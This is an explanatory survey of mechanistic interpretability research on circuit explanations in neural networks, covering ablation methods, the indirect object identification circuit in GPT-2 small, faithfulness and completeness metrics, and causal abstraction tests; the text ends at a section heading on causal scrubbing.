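# Total and faithful circuit explanations of neural networks without strong structural assumptions

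## What a circuit explanation is

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights automatically, through small corrections that bring the network's outputs closer to the right ones on example data, so the people who build a network don't know what procedure it has learned. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover this procedure from the weights and from the values computed inside the network as it runs. Its best-known product is the circuit explanation, an account of which parts of a trained network produce some behaviour and what each part computes.

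A circuit explanation can look convincing even if it covers only some of the behaviour, reaches the right outputs by a route the network does not take, or depends on an untested assumption about how networks are organised. Researchers disagree about how far an explanation can avoid all three failings at once, and about whether it is worth trying. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists the pursuit of complete mechanistic understanding, which it calls "ambitious interpretability", as one of six research orientations.

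### Where the idea came from

Circuits research began with image classifiers. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) reported on thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons, mostly in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. It made three claims, which it called speculative: that features are the basic units of a network, that weighted connections join features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

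A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle or a floppy ear. Olah and colleagues treated features as directions in activation space. An activation is the value a neuron outputs on a given input, and a direction is a fixed weighted combination of the neurons in one layer, or in the simplest case a single neuron. Their main example was a family of curve detectors. The weights from an early curve detector to a later one of the same orientation form a curve of positive values when displayed as an image, which shows that the later detector responds to short pieces of curve arranged along a longer one. To check this explanation, the team set the weights of a curve detector by hand, and the result behaved much like the original.

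Many neurons are hard to interpret this way. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Neurons like this, with several unrelated triggers, are called polysemantic. Olah and colleagues attributed them to superposition, in which a network spreads one feature over many neurons that also serve other features, presumably to fit in more features than it has neurons. They found a clean car detector in one layer, but in the next layer the car signal was spread over neurons that mostly detect dogs. Polysemantic neurons quickly complicate circuits, because when a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, the single connection between them links 25 pairs of meanings.

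Small circuits appealed to them because claims about a circuit can be checked. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what an edit to its weights will do. They thought that, with enough effort, researchers could break down statements about a whole model's behaviour into statements about circuits. A total explanation would have to do this for all of the model's behaviour.

### A network as a graph

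*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) extended the programme to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

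At each position in the text a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. The stream starts out as an encoding of the token at that position. Two kinds of component then read from it and add their outputs back in. Attention heads move information from one position to another. MLP layers (short for multi-layer perceptron) are blocks of ordinary neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple nonlinear function, and they work on one position at a time. Nothing overwrites the stream, so its final state is a running sum:

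final stream = token encoding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

The model converts this sum into logits. Because layers add their outputs together, the output of a head in layer 2 can reach a head in layer 9 without passing through the layers between.

A computational graph represents a network's components as nodes, with an edge wherever one component's output enters another's input. GPT-2 small, the field's standard test model, is the smallest of the GPT-2 models that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP layer, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of GPT-2 small's graph with roughly 32,500 edges, judging by the edge counts and percentages it reports.

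Researchers choose how finely to divide a network into nodes. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) graphed each of five larger models at two levels of detail. The graphs had between 234 and 1,188 nodes when the nodes were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when they used single MLP neurons instead of blocks.

### A subgraph and a replacement rule

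A circuit is a subgraph of the computational graph, offered as the part that produces a stated behaviour. A subgraph cannot run by itself, though. The components in it expect input from components outside it, and something has to stand in for the missing values. Researchers supply the stand-ins by ablation, which means replacing a component's activation with a value that carries little or no information about the input at hand. If A(x) is the component's activation on input x, the four common kinds are these:

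- Zero ablation puts 0 in place of A(x).
- Mean ablation puts in the average of A over a reference set of inputs.
- Resample ablation puts in A(x′), the activation on some other input x′.
- Optimal ablation puts in a learned constant a\*, the one value that keeps the ablated model's outputs as close as possible, on average, to those of the full model.

Li and Janson (2024), who introduced the last of these in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information that later components needed. Spoofing inserts false information, so that the model treats the input as a different one or enters a state it never encountered in training. Only the damage from deletion reflects how much the component matters. On the task described below, most of the damage that the older methods measured for the median component came from spoofing.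 That component caused 11.1% as much damage under optimal ablation as under zero ablation, 17.7% as much as under resample ablation and 33.0% as much as under mean ablation.

The choice of replacement rule also determines which edges belong in the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows this on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes at each position the share of preceding characters that are the letter x. The model uses one edge only to pass along token positions, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit must include the edge, but under resample ablation the information survives and the edge can be left out. The algorithm is fully known but has two correct circuits, so a claim about a circuit is incomplete unless it states the replacement rule.

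### The indirect object identification circuit

The most studied circuit in a language model is the one for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A simple rule suffices: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues generated such prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects.

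They measured success by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 prompts the difference averaged 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of prompts.

To find the parts responsible they worked backwards from the output. They reran the model while swapping one head's contribution, along one chosen path, for its value on a prompt with unrelated names, and noted how far the logit difference moved. They ended with 26 heads in seven classes. The account is easier to follow in the order in which the model computes:

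1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend back to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before, and where. Induction heads reach the same result by a longer route, with help from previous token heads, which pass information about each token to its successor.
2. At the final word, "to", four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pick up this record and pass it to the name movers, lowering the attention those heads pay to "John".
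3. Three name mover heads attend to the earlier names and copy whichever they attend to. With "John" suppressed, that is mostly "Mary".

The other two classes do not fit the simple rule. Instead of copying the name they attend to, the two negative name movers lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculate that this limits the model's loss when it predicts the wrong name. They found the eight backup name movers by accident. When they ablated all three name movers at once, they expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because heads that normally contribute little had taken over. They suspect that the cause is dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, but did not establish this.

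To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside it except the MLP layers, which they left running. They took the averages over prompts with three unrelated names, to remove information about who is who while keeping the grammar. The circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Many papers call this agreement "faithfulness". "Output match" is a safer name, because two computations can produce the same outputs but differ in everything else. Two further criteria, completeness and minimality, were meant to detect missing and unnecessary parts.

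The 87% also depends on the replacement rule. Miller and colleagues scored the same circuit under other reasonable settings. They ablated edges instead of nodes, resampled instead of averaging, or ablated at every token position, and the scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. The setting closest to the original hypothesis gave a median well over 100%, so the isolated circuit favored the right name more strongly than the whole model does.

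### What a good explanation has to do

A total explanation accounts for everything the network does on a stated set of inputs, including its mistakes. The IOI circuit is not total. It misses 13% of the logit difference even by the original paper's own measure. It also doesn't explain what the MLP layers contribute, although the model cannot do the task when all the MLP layers after the first are knocked out. The logit difference is itself a limited measure, since it compares two names and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gives the expected next token 79.7% of the time. The model gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John" almost every time, so explaining that preference does not explain most of the failures.

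A faithful explanation describes the computation that the network performs. Suppose an explanation of GPT-2 small says that the model detects that the word "John" appears twice and then avoids that word. This predicts the right answers on ordinary indirect object identification (IOI) prompts, but an experiment by Wang and colleagues counts against it. They replaced the output of the S-inhibition heads so that it still carried the right repeated word but pointed to the wrong place in the sentence. The average logit difference between the correct name and the repeated name went from 3.55 to −0.99, meaning that the repeated name now had the higher logit on average. When they scrambled the word and kept the place, the difference fell only to 2.45. The heads therefore mainly transmit the position of the repeated name, and the proposed explanation is mostly wrong about the mechanism.

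The third requirement is that the explanation not presuppose what form the mechanism takes. A structural hypothesis is an assumption about this form that a method makes but does not test, such as that each task has a single mechanism. Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for a subgraph that performs IOI with everything outside it set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same edges. The two subgraphs had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both chose the right name on 100% of prompts. Of all the edges in either subgraph, only 4.1% were in both. Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms coexist in normal operation. Alternatively, a search over so many edges might assemble a working subgraph that the network does not use in that form. On either reading, the first subgraph alone was no evidence that the mechanism is unique.

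Another common assumption is that a task's circuit is specific to that task. Li and Subramani tested this on circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks for six tasks. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy only slightly more than ablating another task's circuit. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points with one discovery method and 5.4 with the other.

A copy of the network's weights meets all three requirements. It reproduces every output, including errors, performs exactly the network's computation, and presupposes nothing about the form of the mechanism. But it explains nothing, because nobody can follow an argument made of more than a hundred million numbers. Miller and colleagues similarly note that the entire network, treated as a circuit, trivially gets the best possible score for output match and completeness. An earlier proposal they cite therefore adds simplicity,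 measured by length of description, as a criterion.

A fourth requirement, usually unstated, is legibility, which means the explanation must be short and simple enough for a person to follow. It is the main reason the other three are hard to meet. Wang and colleagues could state the IOI mechanism in three steps because they sorted 26 heads into seven classes, assigned each class one function, and set the MLP layers aside.

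## What it would take to explain all of a behaviour

A total explanation has to account for "all" of a behaviour, which can mean several things. It can mean every input and output, so that the explanation reproduces the network's answer on each prompt, even when that answer is wrong. It can mean every component that contributes, including those that act only after a researcher has removed others. It can also mean every approximation, so that wherever the explanation simplifies what the network computes, it also includes what the simplification leaves out.

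An explanation can be complete in one of these senses and incomplete in another. Wang and colleagues imagine a model that runs two identical subcircuits in parallel and combines their results with an OR, so that either one is enough. A circuit containing only one of them matches the model on every input, mistakes included, but omits half of the mechanism. An inventory of all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, with a one-line description of each, would include every head but would approximate almost everything the heads do.

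How much of a behaviour a circuit explains also depends on which inputs count as part of that behaviour. Wang and colleagues used their circuit to find prompts on which GPT-2 small would fail. Since the model relies on detecting the repeated name, they wrote prompts that repeat both names. In one, John and Mary go to a store, Mary has a good day, and John gives a bottle of milk to someone the model has to name. The wrong name had the higher logit in 23.4% of these prompts, compared with 0.7% of ordinary ones. When the sentence about the good day repeated "John" instead, the share was only 0.4%, so the extra sentence did no harm by itself. The circuit helped find a real weakness, but it doesn't explain what happens on the new prompts. There, the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", which never appears in the prompts behind the original analysis.

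### Scoring the match

Researchers usually judge a circuit's outputs by an average. Let D(C) be the average logit difference when circuit C runs normally and ablation replaces everything outside it. D(M) is the average for the whole model, and D(∅) is the average for the empty circuit, where ablation replaces every component. The normalised score is

F(C) = (D(C) − D(∅)) / (D(M) − D(∅))

F is 0 when the circuit does no better than an empty one, and 1 when it does as well as the whole model on average. It can exceed 1, and it changes with the choice of ablation. Wang and colleagues' 87% is the simpler ratio D(C) / D(M).

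The main weakness of F is that it compares averages. If the model's logit differences on two prompts are +4 and −2, it gets one right and the other wrong. A circuit that gives +1 on both has the same average, so it scores exactly 1 if D(∅) is 0, even though it gets both prompts right and therefore doesn't reproduce the model's mistake.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, compared circuits with their models one input at a time. They tested three circuits: the one for IOI, one for a "greater-than" task (continuing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year), and one for a docstring task (naming the next parameter in the documentation of a Python function). For each task they drew 1,000 prompts and 1,000 replacement prompts to supply the ablated activations, and ran all million combinations. They measured disagreement by KL divergence,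 which is 0 when circuit and model give every token the same probability and grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart.

For the IOI circuit, the divergence averaged 5.15, but it exceeded 9.25 in 1% of combinations and reached 14.64 in the worst. Many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. On the docstring task, seven of the ten worst cases shared one replacement prompt, whose function had a parameter called "file", and the circuit tended to answer "file" even though the prompt it was completing didn't contain the word. The greater-than circuit was more robust, and its most likely token matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

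Some of this disagreement probably comes from how the circuit was tested. Earlier work on IOI paired each prompt with a replacement that differed only in the names. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also let the object and place differ, so the ablated components fed information about the wrong object into the circuit. They defend this choice, but it makes their IOI figures hard to compare with the original ones.

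### Whether circuits reproduce the model's mistakes

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether a circuit differs from its model systematically on the inputs the model gets wrong, rather than on a scattering of unrelated inputs. They gave each prompt a fixed list of candidate answers and took the candidate with the highest logit as the model's or circuit's choice. They then split the prompts by whether the full model was right and measured how often the circuit made the same choice as the model in each group. When the model was wrong, the circuit counted as agreeing only if it chose the same wrong answer.

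The study covers eight settings:

- IOI in GPT-2 small, where the candidates are the two names in the prompt. The model made 884 errors on 100,000 test prompts.
- The docstring task in a four-layer transformer without MLP layers, with 14 candidates. The model made 3,536 errors on 10,000 prompts.
- Six settings from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), a public test suite. Five use multiple-choice science questions from the ARC dataset and one uses subtraction. The models are Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 0.5B.

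For IOI, they tested the circuit Wang and colleagues assembled by hand and circuits from three automatic methods. ACDC goes through the edges and drops each one whose removal barely changes the output. EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate the importance of all edges, and Edge Pruning trains a switch for each edge. The results under mean ablation were as follows.

| Circuit | Size | F | Agreement where the model is right | Agreement where the model is wrong |
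| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By hand | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 edges | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

With only two candidates, a coin toss would match half of the model's errors. All four circuits matched fewer than that, because they usually gave the right name where the model gave the wrong one. As Zhang and colleagues ran them, the three automatic methods searched for a circuit whose probabilities match the model's over the whole vocabulary, whether or not the model answered correctly, so they had no built-in preference for right answers.

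An overall agreement rate would have hidden the problem. One of the IOI test sets has 26,000 prompts, and GPT-2 small gets 225 of them wrong. A circuit that always gave the right name would agree with the model on the other 25,775, or 99.1%, and would explain none of the errors. The handmade circuit agreed with the model on 99.34% of the prompts the model got right (about 25,605) and 14.22% of those it got wrong (about 32), so its overall agreement was 98.6%.

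These errors include only the cases where GPT-2 small prefers the wrong one of two names. Most of the failures that *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* counted probably involve other words, since Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gives the right name a probability of only 49% on average. Zhang and colleagues' test doesn't cover those failures.

Circuits can miss errors even when errors are common in the examples used to find them. Errors are rare on IOI, but on ARC-Challenge, the harder set of science questions, Gemma got 38.4% of the examples wrong. The circuit with 1% of the edges still reproduced 80.3% of Gemma's right answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

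A better alternative explanation is that the model tends to prefer wrong answers by only a small margin, so a slight difference between circuit and model is enough to reverse the choice. Zhang and colleagues checked this by pairing each error with a right answer whose margin was within 0.1 logits of the error's. On some of the MIB settings this removed the gap. Llama's circuit for ARC-Challenge with 2% of the edges matched 80.0% of all right answers and 54.9% of errors, but only 46.7% of the right answers paired with those errors. Other gaps remained, including gaps of 15 to 21 percentage points for Gemma on ARC-Easy at three of the circuit sizes.

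The IOI gap barely changed for the handmade circuit, which matched 94.9% of the close right answers but only 14.8% of the paired errors. For the EAP-IG circuit, the gap fell from 57.4 to 39.5 points. Close calls therefore account for part of the difficulty in reproducing errors on multiple-choice questions, but not for most of it on IOI. The docstring results are mixed, but under mean ablation the EAP-IG circuit reproduced errors slightly better than right answers (69.4% against 65.6%), so circuits are not inherently unable to reproduce both.

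Zhang and colleagues tried several ways to raise agreement on errors. When they gave errors half of the total weight in ACDC's search, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Ablating with activations from prompts that the model gets wrong also raised agreement on errors, but adding a constant to the logit of the repeated name raised it at least as much. Such a constant contains no mechanism, so higher agreement on errors alone is not evidence of a better explanation.

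Their most successful repair restored missing parts to the handmade circuit. They searched 3,574 possible additions, each a head at a particular position in the prompt, and kept 63. On the 26,000 held-out prompts, agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on right answers fell by 0.41 points. The circuit matched 137 more of the model's errors but 106 fewer of its right answers, so overall agreement rose only from 98.6% to 98.7%. Random additions of the same structure raised agreement on errors to between 17% and 41%. Adding a constant to the repeated name's logit raised it to 20%, with the same loss of agreement on right answers.

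Zhang and colleagues also traced how the restored heads produce the errors. In a prompt like "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", some of the restored heads carry information about the object, the bone. This changes what the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers, which then copy the wrong name. When they replaced the object information with information about a snack, the circuit returned to the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. Also freezing the S-inhibition heads' outputs undid 68 of those corrections. The rule "drop the name that occurs twice" doesn't involve the object. The results with kisses and necklaces from uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest a similar gap, although neither study identified which property of the object is responsible.

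This result concerns one circuit and one extension of it, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the same mechanisms occur elsewhere. On 5,200 new prompts, the loss in right answers was 0.85 points, above their preset tolerance of 0.5. Some improvement in reproducing errors was to be expected because the search aimed directly at it, and 56 of the 225 errors remain unexplained. The extension also takes the circuit from 26 head positions to 89, which makes it much harder to follow. Zhang and colleagues regard reproducing errors as a necessary but not sufficient test of an explanation, since a circuit can give the same wrong answer as the model for a different reason.

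### Components that single ablations miss

Wang and colleagues had chosen their heads by their effect on the average logit difference, and a component that matters on fewer than 1% of prompts hardly changes that average. A component can also be missed because another compensates when it is removed. In the imaginary model with two identical subcircuits, ablating both destroys the behaviour, but ablating either one alone changes nothing, so each appears unimportant.

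Something like this happens in GPT-2 small, where the backup name movers take over when the name movers are removed. Similarly, the model needs the MLP layers after the first one as a group, but it still did well when Wang and colleagues removed any one of them.

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout during training caused the compensation. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, which was trained without dropout. Compensation can therefore arise without dropout, though dropout may still contribute to it in GPT-2 small.

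McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer while everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how much that logit falls when they ablate the layer and let the later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. This is surprising because ablating a layer removes its direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

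Suppose a toy model has output y = x + f, where x normally equals the input u. The backup f is 0 when x = u, and equals u otherwise. In a normal run, x supplies the entire output. If x is set to 0, f supplies it instead, so y is still u and the total effect of x is zero.

In the real model, when McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more than usual. They called this the hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less after an ablation. In the middle of the network, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so an ablation there lowered the logit by only about 30% of the layer's direct contribution. The experiments treated whole layers as units, and left open whether later layers also replace other information that the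 ablated layer would have supplied.

It is debatable whether a backup belongs in the explanation. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the component responsible for an output is the one that produces it in the intact network or the one that would take over if that one were removed. An explanation of ordinary runs alone can leave out a component that does nothing in them. But someone who wants to predict the result of an edit needs to know about that component, as does anyone who uses ablation to find out what the ordinary run depends on.

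Low damage from an ablation isn't always a sign of backups, either. In *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations*, Mahale (2026) removed six important IOI heads from GPT-2 small and found that the logit difference fell by only 22% on average, which he attributes to backup mechanisms. But removing six heads at random lowered it by 29%, and the experiment used 50 prompts, so it is weak evidence for any claim about the important heads.

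Wang and colleagues' criterion of completeness under knockouts was designed to catch missing parts. For every set K of components in the circuit C, the quantity

|D(C∖K) − D(M∖K)|

should be small, where C∖K is the circuit without K and M∖K is the model without K. In the two-subcircuit example, let C be one subcircuit and let K be all of it. Then C∖K is empty and fails at the task, but M∖K still contains the other subcircuit and succeeds, so the difference is large and exposes the omission.

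A circuit with 26 parts has about 67 million such sets, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them. The differences were small when they removed random sets or one whole class of heads at a time. A search that built K step by step to maximise the difference found values up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's full logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious meaning. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit that lacked the backup and negative name movers. It came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, while the full circuit was off by 0.46. Tests with random sets and whole classes showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete, but the step-by-step search found similarly large failures in both circuits.

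Even an exhaustive search could miss some of the behaviour. The criterion only tests removals of parts of the circuit, so it reveals an omitted component only if those removals affect the circuit and the model differently. It also relies on the average D, which the model's rare errors barely affect.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, explain why standard searches leave out backups. They treat a circuit as a combination of gates. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one, and an ADDER gate sums their effects. They derive that the smallest circuit with the best output match contains every edge of the AND and ADDER gates but only one edge of each OR gate. A search that optimises for both small size and output match will therefore discard backups even when it works perfectly.

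Most methods start from a normal run and corrupt components to see what breaks, which misses parts of OR gates. Chen, Yang and colleagues add the reverse search, which starts from a corrupted run and restores components to see what recovers. This finds the OR gates but misses parts of AND gates, so they combine the two searches. They also define completeness differently, counting a circuit as complete if the model fails at the task once the circuit is removed. A set of components can pass this test without being able to do the task alone, because removing one input to an AND gate is enough to disable it. Their whole analysis assumes that real networks divide into these gates, which is itself a structural hypothesis.

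Minimality guards against the opposite fault, a circuit with unnecessary parts. For every component v in C there should be some set K of other components in C for which

|D(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − D(C∖K)|

is large. The set K is there because of backups: in a circuit that contains both identical subcircuits, a part of one makes a difference only after the other has gone. In the IOI circuit every component passed, though the bar was low, as some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of the model's value. Minimality cannot detect anything missing, and because one favourable K is enough, it doesn't show that a component matters in a normal run.

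These criteria did not specify how small or large a value should be. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tried to set a standard with three statistical tests. Equivalence requires the circuit and the full model to be about equally likely to outscore each other on a random input. Independence requires the score of the model without the circuit to be statistically independent of the full model's score. Their version of minimality requires each edge in the circuit to matter more than edges on a random path added to it.

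Shi and colleagues ran the tests on six circuits. Two came from transformers compiled from known programs, and both passed all three tests. A circuit for induction (continuing a repeated sequence) passed independence and minimality, and the docstring circuit passed only minimality. The IOI and greater-than circuits failed all three. About 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, could be removed without much effect on how well each circuit's output matched the full model's.

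The IOI and greater-than circuits matched the model significantly better than random subgraphs with 90% of the model's edges, so they are far from arbitrary. But the equivalence test counts only how often the circuit or the model scores higher, not by how much, so large differences in both directions can cancel. Shi and colleagues also did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests pass a circuit that should fail.

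### What the descriptions round off

Even if a circuit matches every output and includes every component, the descriptions of its components may be only roughly true. The IOI explanation describes the name movers as heads that copy the name they attend to. To test this, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended perfectly to a name, and counted a success when that name was among the five tokens with the highest logits. All three heads succeeded more than 95% of the time. This is good evidence that they copy names, but it doesn't show how strongly they do so or what else they write into the residual stream.

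"Backup name mover" is a looser description. Of the eight heads in this class, four resemble the ordinary name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both. One favours the first mention of the repeated name, and one seems to follow the subjects of clauses. The shared label would mislead anyone who used it to predict what a particular head does on a particular prompt.

The experiment's set-up introduces another approximation. Wang and colleagues' mean ablation preserves grammar, so the components outside the circuit still give the circuit information about the kind of sentence it is processing, and the explanation doesn't cover how they compute that information. Wang and colleagues also list the attention patterns of the S-inhibition heads among the things they do not understand, although those heads are central to the explanation.

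Such gaps don't lower any of the scores above, because each score comes from running the network's actual components rather than the descriptions of them. To test the descriptions, a researcher would have to replace the components with their descriptions and count the resulting errors, or use a measure such as surprise accounting, which tries to quantify what an explanation leaves unexplained.

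## Matching the output and matching the mechanism

A circuit can match a network's output on every input without being faithful to how the network computes it. The formulas (x + y) + z and x + (y + z) are equal for all numbers, but only the first computes x + y as an intermediate step. If a network uses the second, an explanation based on the first is unfaithful, and comparing outputs can't detect the error.

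Faithfulness therefore concerns the steps between input and output, and it is easy to conclude too much from evidence about them. Researchers may be able to decode x + y from a network's activations even though nothing later in the network uses it. If changing some neurons changes the output, those neurons matter, but they could hold x + y, x alone, or something else. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) treat what can be decoded, what affects the output, and what a component does as separate claims that need separate evidence. To establish what a component does, they want researchers to state the operation it supposedly performs and derive predictions that would distinguish this account from its rivals.

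### Two subcircuits of one small network

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* (2026) is the fourth post in the LessWrong series "Which Circuit is it?", which compares rival explanations in networks small enough to check exhaustively. The main example has two small hidden layers and computes XOR, so its output should be 1 when exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1. The researchers listed all of its subcircuits, each keeping some neurons and connections and dropping the rest.

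Several subcircuits gave the right answer on all four possible inputs, and many of them were not contained in one another. Two of the best, numbers 34 and 44, keep different sets of neurons. Size doesn't determine which is the better explanation, because different subcircuits can have the same number of connections.

The researchers then tested both subcircuits with added noise and on inputs far outside the training data, such as (0, 10) in place of (0, 1). Both sometimes disagreed with the network under noise, but neither subcircuit was clearly better on either test. In a second network, trained almost without noise, subcircuit 44 was more robust to noise, but subcircuit 47 did better on distant inputs.

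Next they set a neuron to a new value in both the network and the subcircuit and compared how far the two outputs moved. When the new values were within the neuron's normal range, subcircuit 34 matched the network slightly better than subcircuit 44 did. With extreme values most subcircuits matched it well, probably because each neuron's activation function flattens out at the extremes and hides the differences. Changing neurons outside the subcircuits had little effect, as it should, when the new values were within the normal range, but with extreme values every subcircuit stopped matching the network.

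The fourth post copies neuron values between a clean run and a run on a different input. For several subcircuits, copying their clean values into the other run always restored the clean answer, and copying the other run's values into the clean run always destroyed it, so this test did not distinguish them. Copying the values of the neurons outside each subcircuit did distinguish them. Subcircuit 34 scored best because the neurons outside it were least able to restore or disrupt the answer on their own. But several versions of subcircuit 34 have the same neurons and different connections, and they all scored the same.

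Interventions therefore narrowed the list of candidate explanations but left more than one, even though the network had only four ordinary inputs and the list was complete. The researchers also had no way to confirm that 34 is correct, because they know which function the network computes but not how it computes it. 34's overall lead in the earlier interventions came from averaging four scores, an average the researchers call naive.

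### Interchange interventions

These experiments compare a network with a part of itself. An explanation in words also needs a test of the quantities it mentions, such as "the sum of the first two numbers". The standard test is the interchange intervention, which replaces some activations in one run with those from another and compares the result with the explanation's prediction.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain it with an imaginary network that adds three digits x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network stores x + y at some location L₁, keeps z at another location L₂, and then adds the two. A location here is a group of neurons. The test goes as follows:

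1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3). The output is 6.
2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and record the activations at L₁. Under the hypothesis these encode 4 + 5 = 9.
3. Run it on the base input again, but overwrite L₁ with the recorded activations.
4. Make the same change in the proposed algorithm. The partial sum becomes 9, z is still 3, and the result is 12.
5. Check whether the network also outputs 12.

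Other mechanisms would give different results. If L₁ held only x, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If L₁ held the total of all three numbers and alone determined the output, the output would be 15. If the network did not use L₁, the output would stay at 6. All these networks add correctly on ordinary inputs, so only the swap distinguishes them.

There are 1,000 possible inputs, so there are a million pairs of base and source. If the prediction holds for every pair, and a similar test succeeds for L₂, the algorithm correctly describes the network at this level of detail. It still leaves out how the network adds x and y.

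The test also improves on probing, in which researchers train a separate model to read a quantity from the activations. A probe might read z from L₁ only because the activations there correlate with z. But if the network outputs 12 after the swap, the source's z, which was 6, did not affect the output, so the network is not using L₁ to get information about z.

### When an algorithm is an abstraction of a network

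Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give the general condition. It needs two translations. The alignment map τ takes the network's activations and returns the value of each variable in the algorithm. A second map, ω, takes an intervention on the network and returns the matching intervention on the algorithm. If M is the network and A the algorithm, then for every intervention i that ω covers,

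τ(Solve(Mᵢ)) = Solve(A_ω(i))

Solve(Mᵢ) stands for all the values in the network after we apply intervention i and recompute everything downstream. On the left side, we intervene on the network and then map the result to the algorithm, while on the right side, we first map the intervention to the algorithm and then carry it out there.

In the addition example, i overwrites L₁ with its activations from (4, 5, 6). On the left, the network runs with this change, and τ gives a partial sum of 9, a third number of 3 and an output of 12. On the right, ω turns i into "set the partial sum to 9", and the algorithm also gives 9, 3 and 12, so the two sides agree. If L₁ held only x, the network would output 9 instead of 12, and the two sides would disagree.

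This condition either holds or fails, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes it as a graded measure of faithfulness. If the base and the source are always the same input, each swap puts back the value that was already there, and the measure reduces to ordinary agreement between outputs.

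Like the average scores for circuits, this accuracy can be high even when the algorithm always fails on one kind of input. Geiger and colleagues leave open how to combine the individual comparisons and mention earlier work that takes the largest discrepancy instead of the average.

The 2021 paper applied the method to a difficult language task. Given two sentences full of words like "every", "some" and "not", a model had to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A model based on BERT, an early transformer, got 88% right, and an older type of network got 46%. Geiger and colleagues tested whether either model implemented parts of a tree-shaped algorithm that compares matching phrases and combines the results. The BERT model partly followed it, but the older network did not.

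Before running these tests, the researchers had to search for the locations that might hold each variable. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls this a clear limitation of the method, because researchers who test the wrong locations can miss structure that is there. A low score therefore doesn't rule out the algorithm. A high score can also mislead, because an unrestricted choice of alignment map can make an algorithm appear to fit a network that doesn't use it.

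### Causal scrubbing

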